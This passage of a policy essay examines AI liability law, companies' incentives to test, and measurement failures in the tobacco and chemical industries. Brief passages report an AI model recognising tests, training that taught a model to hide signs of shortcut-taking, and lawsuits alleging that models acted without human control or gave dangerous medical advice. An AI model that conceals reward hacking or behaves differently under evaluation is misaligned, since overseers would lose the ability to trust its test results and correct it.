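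The clinic itself couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its records, because the directive compensates people rather than businesses and excludes data used for professional purposes. American courts also generally leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law. A clause limiting the vendor's liability could therefore affect who pays for the rebuilding far more than anyone's account of the cause.

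In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that controlled her seizures, and was effectively practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepted that label, it might compare the chatbot's advice with what a competent doctor would have said, a much stricter standard than most people apply to software.

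### Bills to shrink or extend liability

In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to limit developers' liability for the worst harms. The bill covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including, according to Fortune (2026), cases where AI helped someone make or use weapons of mass destruction. The protection applied only if the developer hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026).

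A bill like this might persuade developers to publish more, and it would spare a careful company from ruin after a disaster it couldn't have prevented. But under the bill's threshold, a careless developer would have remained liable for an accident that killed 99 people and could have owed nothing for one that killed 100.

The exception for recklessness could also have discouraged testing, because recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that tested thoroughly, found a danger and released the model anyway might have lost its protection, while one that never tested could have argued that it knew of no danger. The required reports would have corrected this only if they had to include the results of meaningful tests.

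Anthropic opposed the bill, and its spokesman called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That description overstates the bill's protection, since developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. PPC Land reports that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February and that it faced a committee deadline of April 24. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

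Other proposals would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. It doesn't appear to have become law either. California lawmakers dropped liability provisions before passing the state's AI safety law, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

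### Does testing help or hurt a company in court?

Test results can help a company prove that it took care, or help a claimant prove that the company foresaw the harm. If companies expect the results to be used against them more than in their defense, they have a reason to test less, or at least to write less down.

Some current cases support this worry. In Garcia's case, the judge found that the defendants might owe a duty of care partly because the complaint was full of allegations that they knew the risks. These included an allegation that Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. The complaint also used Google's caution against it by alleging that the company had cited its safety policies when it refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders.

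Monitoring can have the same effect. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in April 2026, claiming that it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent not to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is much easier to use if the company has no record of a warning.

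But a company can also be liable for harms it didn't look for, because negligence covers harms it should have foreseen. The Raines argue that OpenAI failed to use detection tools it already had. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' complaints accuse the company of releasing models with too little safety testing. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. If they win on that, companies will need evidence before they call a product safe, though some may respond by making vaguer claims.

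The EU directive gives companies less to gain from ignorance, because the state-of-the-art defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. A product that lacks legally required logging is also presumed defective. But while a company must disclose the relevant evidence it has, which can include compiling existing data into a new document, it has no results to disclose if it never ran a test. The claimant may then have to prove the defect with much weaker evidence.

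Requiring companies to test would remove more of this incentive than only requiring them to share what they find. Duties to report incidents, such as those in SB 53, mostly begin after a company has discovered something. A safe harbour could instead protect a company that ran adequate tests and acted on the results. But if companies decided which tests were adequate, the protection could reward them for choosing easy ones.

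American evidence law already offers a narrower protection. In federal court, claimants generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective, because lawmakers didn't want to punish companies for fixing things. This rule reduces the legal risk of repairing a fault. It does little for a company that found the danger beforehand and released the product anyway, and there are good reasons not to protect that company.

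Nobody appears to have measured how often AI companies drop or narrow a test because of legal advice. Some have published damaging results despite the risk of lawsuits. OpenAI released its figures on suicidal users and on ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies while the Raines were suing it, and Anthropic published Mythos 5's poor results in its simulated versions of the break-ins. But outsiders can see only the tests that companies chose to run and publish, and the incentive to drop or narrow a test is probably strongest for optional studies of dangers that nobody outside the company could detect.

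### Insurers' demand for data

Insurance could give AI companies a financial reason to test their products before anybody sues them. An insurer has to estimate how often a product will cause harm and how much each case will cost, so it could ask a company for test results and incident records, and charge more if the company refused.

Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that uses such a clause doesn't need the AI company's test data. In Europe, the directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but the first report isn't due until the end of 2030.

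Even willing insurers would probably collect the most data on ordinary failures, since they set prices largely from past claims. They have no past claims for an AI catastrophe, and they normally cap what they will pay, so losses far above the cap hardly affect the price. So insurance seems more likely to improve records on faulty customer service agents than on loss of control.

### Harms that are too diffuse or too large

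Compensation works best when a solvent company causes an identifiable person a loss that a court can measure. Diffuse harms rarely meet these conditions. When changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites, the sites lost revenue and the public lost some of its access to independent reporting. Under the EU directive, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves give anyone a claim. The news sites might have a claim under another law, such as competition law, but their readers would struggle to prove their individual losses.

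Very large harms raise a different problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster would do damage $L$ with probability $p$, and the company's assets and insurance are together worth $A$, its expected bill is at most

$$p \times \min(L, A)$$

Suppose a company with $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's expected bill is no more than $10 billion. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives the company at most a tenth of the financial incentive to prevent the disaster that it would have if it bore the full cost. Human extinction would leave no claimants or courts, so the expected bill for the event itself is zero.

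The EU directive forbids caps on a company's liability, but unlimited liability doesn't help victims if the company is bankrupt. The directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. It also leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions, which hold a plant's operator liable without proof of fault. These conventions limit the operator's liability but require insurance up to a set amount, which guarantees that some money is available. Neither condition in Illinois's SB 3444 would have guaranteed victims any compensation.

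The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. A jury would then have to decide how close the accident came to catastrophe, which current tests and incident records measure badly.

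Courts can also order a company to change its conduct. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court for such an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and alleges that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models acted without human control. Because the groups are seeking an injunction rather than damages, they don't have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law still have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

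## How did the tobacco industry's account of risk shape what was measured?

In 1954 American cigarette companies answered research linking smoking to lung cancer with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. By 1986 the council was boasting of over $130 million in research support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), a comparison of the tobacco and technology industries.

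The federal judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that tobacco companies began a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny the link between smoking and disease, even though they acknowledged it in their internal documents.

### Research on everything but cigarettes

Most of the council's money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Abdalla and Abdalla report that lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and that they rejected proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. The lawyers preferred basic research on cancer, or studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

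Much of this research was good, and some of it was important. For example, the industry promoted work on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this tactic "industrial distraction", because sound findings about one cause can draw attention away from another. Suppose ten equally good teams each study a different possible cause of lung cancer, and a funder supports all but the one studying cigarettes. The nine funded teams can all report accurate results, but anyone who reads only their papers will get a badly distorted idea of what causes lung cancer.

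A funder can influence research without corrupting anyone. Scientists already differ in the questions they ask and the methods they trust, so a company can support those whose work suits it and leave them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from heart medicine, where drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe. The funding often made those researchers prominent, which spread their methods.

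The tobacco industry's funding of distracting research delayed public acceptance of the harms of smoking but couldn't prevent scientists from finding them. Epidemiologists could interview smokers and count deaths without a cigarette company's permission, and the Surgeon General's 1964 report expressed a scientific consensus that smoking causes disease. Researchers who study AI systems often need logs and access that only the developer can give them. The same funding strategy could therefore do more damage in AI, where fewer outsiders can answer the questions that the funding neglects.

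### A machine that smoked cigarettes

The official tar rating is a clearer case of a measurement going wrong. Tar is the residue that smoke leaves on a filter, minus water and nicotine, and it contains substances that cause cancer. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, told cigarette companies they could generally state their brands' tar and nicotine yields if they measured them with a standard smoking machine and made no health claims.

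The FTC's smoking machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute, and stopped at a set distance from the end of the cigarette. Industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size. The FTC wanted a uniform way to compare brands, and most public health officials at the time believed that less tar would mean less lung cancer. The agency never meant the machine to imitate a person, as it explained decades later in the Federal Register (2008).

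The average machine-measured tar yield of cigarettes sold in the United States fell 44%, from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (Monograph 13, 2001) explains how manufacturers lowered the readings. Some changes reduced the number of puffs the machine took. Faster-burning paper used up the tobacco sooner, and a longer paper wrap around the filter made the machine stop earlier, although a smoker could keep going and burn the tobacco under the wrap.

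The most important change was to put rings of tiny holes in the filter. When the machine drew on the cigarette, air came in through these vents and diluted the smoke, so a 35-millilitre puff contained less tar. If $v$ is the share of the puff that is air from the vents, then the puff that would deliver as much smoke as before, in millilitres, is

$$V = \frac{35}{1 - v}$$

| Brand | Air from vents | Puff needed to make up for it |
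|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies, smokers took puffs averaging 43 millilitres, close to the volume needed to cancel out the vents on a Marlboro Light, the best-selling light cigarette. They also waited an average of only 34 seconds between puffs, while the machine waited nearly a minute. Smokers could therefore make up for the vents with little effort and probably without noticing.

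Nobody takes a 206-millilitre puff, but smokers of the lowest-tar brands could get more smoke by covering the vents with their lips or fingers. The vents were usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. When researchers taped over all the vents on one cigarette rated at about 4 milligrams of tar, the machine's reading rose to 12.6 milligrams.

Scientists disagreed about how much blocking the vents mattered in practice. An independent study found that covering half the vents raised the tar from ultra-light cigarettes by 63%, while an industry study found 27%. The independent researchers had used bigger and more frequent puffs, which may explain the difference. Covering the vents of Marlboro Lights with lips or fingers did not measurably change how much carbon monoxide smokers took in. Blocked vents were probably a problem mainly for the brands with the lowest tar ratings, while bigger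 puffs were probably the main problem for popular brands.

Smokers adjusted in these ways to get nicotine, and tar came with it in a fairly fixed ratio. Even brands with the lowest official yield, 0.1 milligrams, had plenty of nicotine to extract. Their tobacco contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams, about as much as the average American brand's 10.2. Researchers who measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' blood found little or no relation between its level and the brand's rating.

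### Did light cigarettes cause less cancer?

Some good evidence at first suggested that filtered and lower-tar cigarettes reduced the risk of lung cancer. From the late 1960s, several epidemiological studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked them, and researchers repeated the result in different populations. If the lower tar had caused the difference, lung cancer should have become rarer as these brands took over the market.

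But lung cancer death rates kept rising. They didn't peak among white American men until 1990, and were still rising among women when the National Cancer Institute published its review. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the later study used cigarettes with much lower tar ratings, yet their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes they smoked and how long they had smoked.

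The institute suggests two reasons the earlier studies could have been misleading. People who chose light cigarettes were often worried about their health, so they may have been more likely to quit or cut down later. The usual adjustment for cigarettes per day could also hide harm. Suppose someone who smoked 20 regular cigarettes a day switches to 25 light ones and takes in the same amount of tar as before. An adjusted study compares this person with people who smoke 25 regular cigarettes, so the light brand appears safer even though switching didn't help.

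This evidence doesn't rule out some benefit from lower-tar cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence didn't support a claim of reduced harm, and that anyone making such a claim had to prove it. It put the burden of proof on them because false reassurance is dangerous. Many smokers switched to light brands instead of quitting, and quitting would certainly have reduced their risk.

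The companies' denial that smoking caused disease probably also deprived smokers of a chance at less harmful cigarettes. Manufacturers had studied filters that removed particular poisons and catalysts, such as palladium, that reduced carcinogens in smoke. They never sold a product using these methods that was scientifically shown to be less harmful. The institute points out that a company that insisted its cigarettes caused no disease couldn't advertise a new one as safer. It therefore had little commercial reason to pay for the studies that would prove it. This is perhaps the most direct link in the tobacco record between how the industry described a risk and what it chose to measure.

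### What the companies knew about the test

Cigarette makers knew long before the public did that machine tests could understate how much smoke people inhaled. In a 1975 memo on Marlboro and Marlboro Lights, a company employee wrote that smokers got the same amounts of tar and nicotine from both. Designers used the term "elasticity" for a cigarette's ability to give a low reading on the machine but more smoke to a person who drew harder on it.

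The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999, and in August 2006 Judge Kessler ruled that they had conspired to break the federal racketeering law. According to Public Citizen, their false statements covered the supposed health benefits of light cigarettes, the addictiveness of nicotine and the way companies designed cigarettes to deliver it. Kessler found that the companies knew light cigarettes were no less harmful and had promoted them as safer to keep people smoking. She banned terms such as "light", and an appeals court upheld her finding of liability and nearly all of her remedies in 2009 (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids). The companies fought for 16 years over corrective signs in shops, which went up in October 2023 (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc. et al*).

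For four decades, the FTC had let companies advertise their ratings as "per FTC Method". Philip Morris told the Supreme Court that the agency had required it to publish the ratings and had authorised words like "light", but the FTC had done neither. FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz noted that the companies had research showing that lower ratings didn't mean lower intake, but had never presented it to the agency.

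The companies' secrecy explains only part of the delay. Independent researchers reported in 1983 that smokers of low-yield cigarettes took in no less nicotine. When the FTC proposed changes to the test in 1997, the companies wanted to keep the old one. But public health agencies also asked for a postponement so that scientists could review the whole method, and nobody could agree on a replacement.

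In November 2008 the FTC withdrew its guidance, over the objections of all four major American manufacturers. Lorillard suggested a disclaimer such as "results may vary", and Philip Morris warned of a "tar derby", in which each company would choose the test method that made its own cigarettes look best. That warning was reasonable, since a common test does stop companies from picking their own. The FTC replied in its Federal Register notice that the ratings were "confusing at best", and that their official appearance made it harder to warn smokers not to trust them.

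### Making the smoker responsible

When smokers sued, cigarette companies also argued that people knew the risks and had freely chosen to smoke. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody had proved any harm, but both arguments protect the manufacturer. If smoking is purely a personal choice, the relevant facts are what the smoker knew and did, and there is no need to examine why the company put the vents where smokers' lips would cover them.

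Both the cigarette's design and smokers' behaviour contributed to the harm that the tar test missed. Smokers took bigger puffs and covered the vents, but most didn't know the vents existed, and they were addicted to a drug that the cigarette was designed to deliver. The test measured only the cigarette, and a study of smokers that ignored the design would have missed the harm too. Researchers had to measure what happened when a person smoked a particular cigarette.

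Bak-Coleman and colleagues find the same shift of blame from product to user in other industries. Carmakers blamed drivers and pedestrians for crashes, and fossil fuel companies sponsored work on the carbon footprints of individuals. In technology, they cite a study in which Facebook argued that users contributed more to political polarisation than its algorithm did. They also give a more innocent reason why so much research is about users, which is that platforms have given outside scientists some data on what people post and share but little way to examine the algorithms.

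OpenAI's misuse defence in the Raine case is another version of the argument, though its own researchers do measure how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users.

### Who pays for research on AI?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* takes its name from Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry effort to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar financial ties among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company, and 32 (97%) had some financial tie, counting graduate fellowships and past jobs.

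The 58% doesn't suggest that companies singled out ethicists, because the same share of all AI professors whose funding could be determined (48 of 83) had also received money directly. The companies were evidently paying for AI research in general. Abdalla and Abdalla also didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones, and they say they can't prove any intention to influence academia. They chose the tobacco analogy partly because people already react badly to it, which helps it get attention but doesn't add to the evidence.

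Bak-Coleman and colleagues have better evidence that a company's involvement can affect results, though nearly all of it concerns social media. When Meta's researchers reported that Facebook was good for people's well-being, they accepted results with $p < 0.1$, where $p$ is the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect. Academics who worked with Meta on possible harm to the 2020 US election used much stricter criteria. One of their studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. That result had $p = 0.015$ but was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Such corrections are good practice, but if researchers apply them only to possible harms, the published record will make the product look safer than it is.

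Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election research, and the published study didn't mention them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures the pollution. Meta may have had a good reason to reduce harmful content around an election, but the results reflected a platform with less of it than usual.

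### Demanding evidence before acting

Cigarette companies often argued that nobody should act until scientists knew more. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) presents three such arguments with the subject removed, so that readers have to guess which industry each is about. The arguments are hard to tell apart, though one is from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill.

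The doctor and the members of Congress used similar wording, but the evidence available to them was very different. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported a consensus about smoking. The members of Congress were writing about mass casualties from AI, which had never happened, so their request for more evidence was much more reasonable than the doctor's. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everybody who asks for evidence as an ally of industry.

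"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" mainly argues that a government that waits for strong evidence will systematically neglect certain risks, whatever anyone's motives. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and a disaster without precedent leaves no record until it happens. The paper therefore proposes 15 goals for laws that would produce evidence first. This is a good answer to uncertainty, because a duty to test and keep records can be justified before anybody knows how large the risk is.

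They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta. The article should have disclosed these ties, and readers might have judged it differently had they known. But the article called for incident reporting, testing and monitoring of AI, whereas the tobacco council's lawyers refused to pay for research that might confirm the danger.

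### Open warnings and reassuring numbers

The tobacco and AI industries differ most in what they admit. Cigarette makers spent decades denying a harm that they acknowledged in their own documents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish rules for dealing with catastrophic risk, and their critics are at least as likely to accuse them of exaggerating that risk as of downplaying it.

The history of light cigarettes is more relevant because it shows that a company can mislead people about a danger they already fear. Smokers bought light brands because they were worried about cancer, and the tar rating reassured them. An AI company could warn the world about loss of control and then publish a low score on a test that has little to do with it. xAI's 2025 honesty threshold came close to this. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many benchmarks meant to measure whether a model is harmless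 mostly reflected how capable it was.

An AI test could also go wrong in this way without any dishonesty. Engineers had to design cigarettes to score well on smoking machines, because a cigarette can't detect the machine. An AI model can sometimes recognise a test, and training can unintentionally teach it to hide signs of a problem, as happened when Google accidentally penalised a model for writing about its shortcuts. Google published its mistake, whereas the cigarette companies withheld their research on smokers. But a search for incriminating memos, which worked well against the tobacco companies, would find nothing in a case like this, so somebody has to compare the test results with what the model does in real use.

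AI also has benefits that cigarettes lack, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. Health officials could recommend quitting without worrying about what smokers would lose, but anyone who wants to restrict an AI model has to consider its uses in medicine, science and ordinary work as well as its dangers. This makes honest measurement harder, because a company can publish accurate studies of the benefits and leave others to study the harms. Meta, for instance, has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve and encourages them to vote. Even if those findings are all true, they don't show whether the platform does more good than harm.

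Finally, people know far more about the tobacco companies than about AI companies. Lawsuits made some 33 million pages of the tobacco companies' internal papers public. Without those papers, it would be very hard to distinguish a deliberate strategy from ordinary self-interest or honest error. Outsiders have only scattered leaks and voluntary disclosures from AI companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce a fuller record, but for now nobody can say with much confidence whether any gap between an AI company's warnings and its tests is intentional.

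## What did the chemical industry count, and what did it miss?

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". The rate measured how often workers got hurt in ordinary accidents. It was almost no help in predicting whether a tower would overflow with fuel, as one did just before the explosion.

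The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how the explosion happened. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and the liquid poured into an old drum with a chimney open to the air. It shot out of the chimney and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

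### Personal safety and process safety

After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under former Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished two kinds of safety. *Personal safety* means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. *Process safety* means preventing leaks, fires and explosions by keeping hazardous material and energy contained.

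A company can reduce falls with handrails and training, but it prevents explosions by inspecting pipes, testing alarms and replacing dangerous equipment. BP had become fairly good at the first kind of work, and took its declining injury rates as a sign that it was doing the second kind well too. In 2005, the annual safety report for its refining business tracked eight measures, four on injuries or driving and four on the environment.

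BP wasn't unusual in this. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal worker safety agency, required companies to record injuries but not near-explosions, and it focused its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. A refinery with few falls could therefore look safe to both its owner and its regulator.

### How an injury rate can fall as the danger grows

OSHA's injury rate is

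$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working full time for a year. OSHA leaves deaths out of this rate. BP included them, but counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers, who together work 4 million hours a year. Its managers run a successful campaign against falls but postpone maintenance, which makes an explosion like the one at Texas City ten times as likely.

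| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injuries a year | 20 | 14 |
| Injury rate in a year without an explosion | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Chance of an explosion each year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected deaths from explosions each year | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The injury rate improves by 30% while the expected number of deaths from explosions rises tenfold. There is no explosion in 49 years out of 50, so the rate in those years doesn't reflect the added danger. Even if the rate included a yearly average of the 195 people whom an explosion would kill or injure, it would still fall, from about 1.02 to 0.90.

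Judging managers by the injury rate also rewards the wrong choice. Preventing falls can improve the rate within months, but a safer drum may not change it for decades. Consultants who surveyed Texas City shortly before the explosion found that individual safety counted for or against managers "on their current watch", while the consequences of neglected equipment might come later, under a successor.

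### What BP already knew

There is unusually direct evidence that the injury rate affected a decision. BP's vice president for health, safety and the environment in refining told the Chemical Safety Board that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because personal injury rates had improved.

But BP had plenty of other information. It counted *loss of containment* incidents, in which material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it. According to the Baker Panel, Texas City had 399 of these in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. A rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though better reporting could explain some of it. In August 2004 the refinery's own process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents so far that year. Eight days before the explosion,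 a business plan included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

Five years earlier, in 2000, three serious incidents had occurred at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland. British investigators afterwards criticised the company's reliance on injury figures, and BP itself acknowledged that such figures could create a false sense of security.

Cost-cutting explains part of the failure. BP ordered a 25% budget cut in 1999 and sought another for 2005, though the refinery's head reversed less than half of the second. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. The reassuring injury rate made it easier to justify spending less, but BP might have done so even with an accurate measure of the danger.

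A change to BP's bonuses suggests that measuring safety isn't enough if the results have no consequences. BP's Texas City refinery recorded how often staff completed process safety tasks on time, such as repairs that an inspection had called for. In 2003 BP stopped using this figure to calculate bonuses. The rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to the bonus change. Other pressures may have contributed, but the refinery's existing records already showed that these tasks were late.

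### Four tiers of warning

The Chemical Safety Board asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, to create better measures together. The result, API Recommended Practice 754 (2010), combines *lagging indicators*, which count failures after they happen, with *leading indicators*, which measure weakening safeguards before an accident.

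The standard has four tiers. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines the first two, and *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (Keim, 2012) describes the other two.

| Tier | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A leak causes a fire that does at least $100,000 of damage |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak causes a fire that does $5,000 of damage |
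| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stop short of the first two tiers | Liquid in a tower rises above its safe limit, but none escapes |
| 4 | How well the company maintains its safeguards | The share of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule |

The Texas City refinery had warning signs that would now belong in the lower tiers. In more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer records. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the follow-up actions from its process safety incident investigations.

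Companies calculate rates for Tiers 1 and 2 with the injury-rate formula, counting releases instead of injuries. This lets them compare refineries of different sizes. Companies adopted the rates quickly, and Keim reported that those with 91% of American refining capacity sent the API their 2011 figures.

The main objection is statistical. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* warned that most sites would have too few Tier 1 and 2 events for the numbers to mean much. If a refinery averages one Tier 1 event a year, and the events are independent, it will have none in about 37% of years. If the danger doubles and the average rises to two, it will still have one or none in about 41% of years, so a manager who looked at one good year could easily miss the change.

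Tiers 3 and 4 provide more data, but each company chooses its own measures and mostly keeps the results internal. Keim's defence was that refineries and chemical plants differ too much for one list of leading indicators to suit them all. The difficulty is real, but this arrangement leaves outsiders unable to compare sites on the measures that might give the earliest warning.

The union had left the drafting committee in August 2009, objecting that management had too many votes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) finally accepted the third edition of the standard as an adequate alternative to what the board had requested. It also noted that the committee never included the environmental groups, community leaders and regulators the board had wanted.

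Leading indicators can also mislead. The number of overdue inspections that BP reported at Texas City fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, just before the explosion, though the records for some types of equipment are missing. BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, had either 250 or 51,870 overdue piping inspections in 2005, depending on whether one counted piping systems or the individual points where inspectors measure pipe thickness. BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington state reported almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker Panel's consultants found overdue vessel inspections and numerous overdue piping inspections there.

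Keim cited the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who thinks an indicator needs to measure how well the controls are working and that it matters little whether it is called leading or lagging. By that standard, even a complete list of inspections would have been inadequate if it didn't record whether the tower's gauge and alarm worked.

### Bhopal and the count of toxic releases

On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released poisonous gas that killed thousands of people.

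Union Carbide blamed sabotage. Consultants the company hired from Arthur D. Little concluded that a disgruntled worker had deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. Critics replied that water could have entered by accident while workers were washing nearby pipes, and pointed to the safeguards that were out of action. The chemical's refrigeration system was switched off, the flare tower was disconnected for repairs, and the scrubber could not neutralise all the escaping gas. In 2010 an Indian court convicted former managers of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence, but no court has tried anyone for the alleged sabotage.

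The two accounts are compatible, because even if a saboteur added the water, the missing safeguards made the release far worse. But they lead to different precautions. A company that fears sabotage will screen its workers and guard its tanks, while one that fears decaying equipment will test its refrigeration. A Tier 4 indicator would have recorded the disabled equipment however the water got in.

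In 1986 the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Beierle writes in *Environmental Information Disclosure* that one "low-profile provision" of the act created the Toxics Release Inventory. For the inventory, certain manufacturers must report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, and the government must publish the data.

Reported releases of more than 300 chemicals later fell by over 45%. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* explains why this drop can't simply be credited to the law. Only facilities covered by the inventory had to report, so there are no matching figures for other facilities, and the totals don't show how far releases would have fallen without the law. There is some evidence that disclosure put pressure on companies. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* cites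 stock market studies that found unusual drops in heavy polluters' share prices when their figures came out. Such drops would give executives a reason to reduce emissions, but also to make the reported figures look better.

The inventory also counts releases in pounds, which are a poor guide to how poisonous the releases are or who is exposed. A factory that replaced 100 pounds of a mild irritant with 10 pounds of a potent carcinogen would report a 90% improvement. Companies used different methods to estimate their releases. Reported releases fell much more in high-income areas than elsewhere.

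Businesses had the opposite complaint, that the inventory exaggerated releases. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010), a chapter for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites Nancy Klinefelter, whose ceramics business had 15 employees. She told a congressional committee that her firm's lead "releases" included the lead paint it put on its pottery, which was a use of lead, not a release.

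The inventory's annual count of releases also mainly measures routine pollution, and this limit matters more for catastrophic risk. A plant with a huge tank of poison and broken safeguards releases almost nothing until the day the tank fails. A plant like the one in Bhopal, where the disaster helped to produce the inventory, could therefore have looked clean on it. Other parts of the 1986 law addressed the danger of such accidents by requiring communities to plan for emergencies.

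### Which studies of bisphenol A counted?

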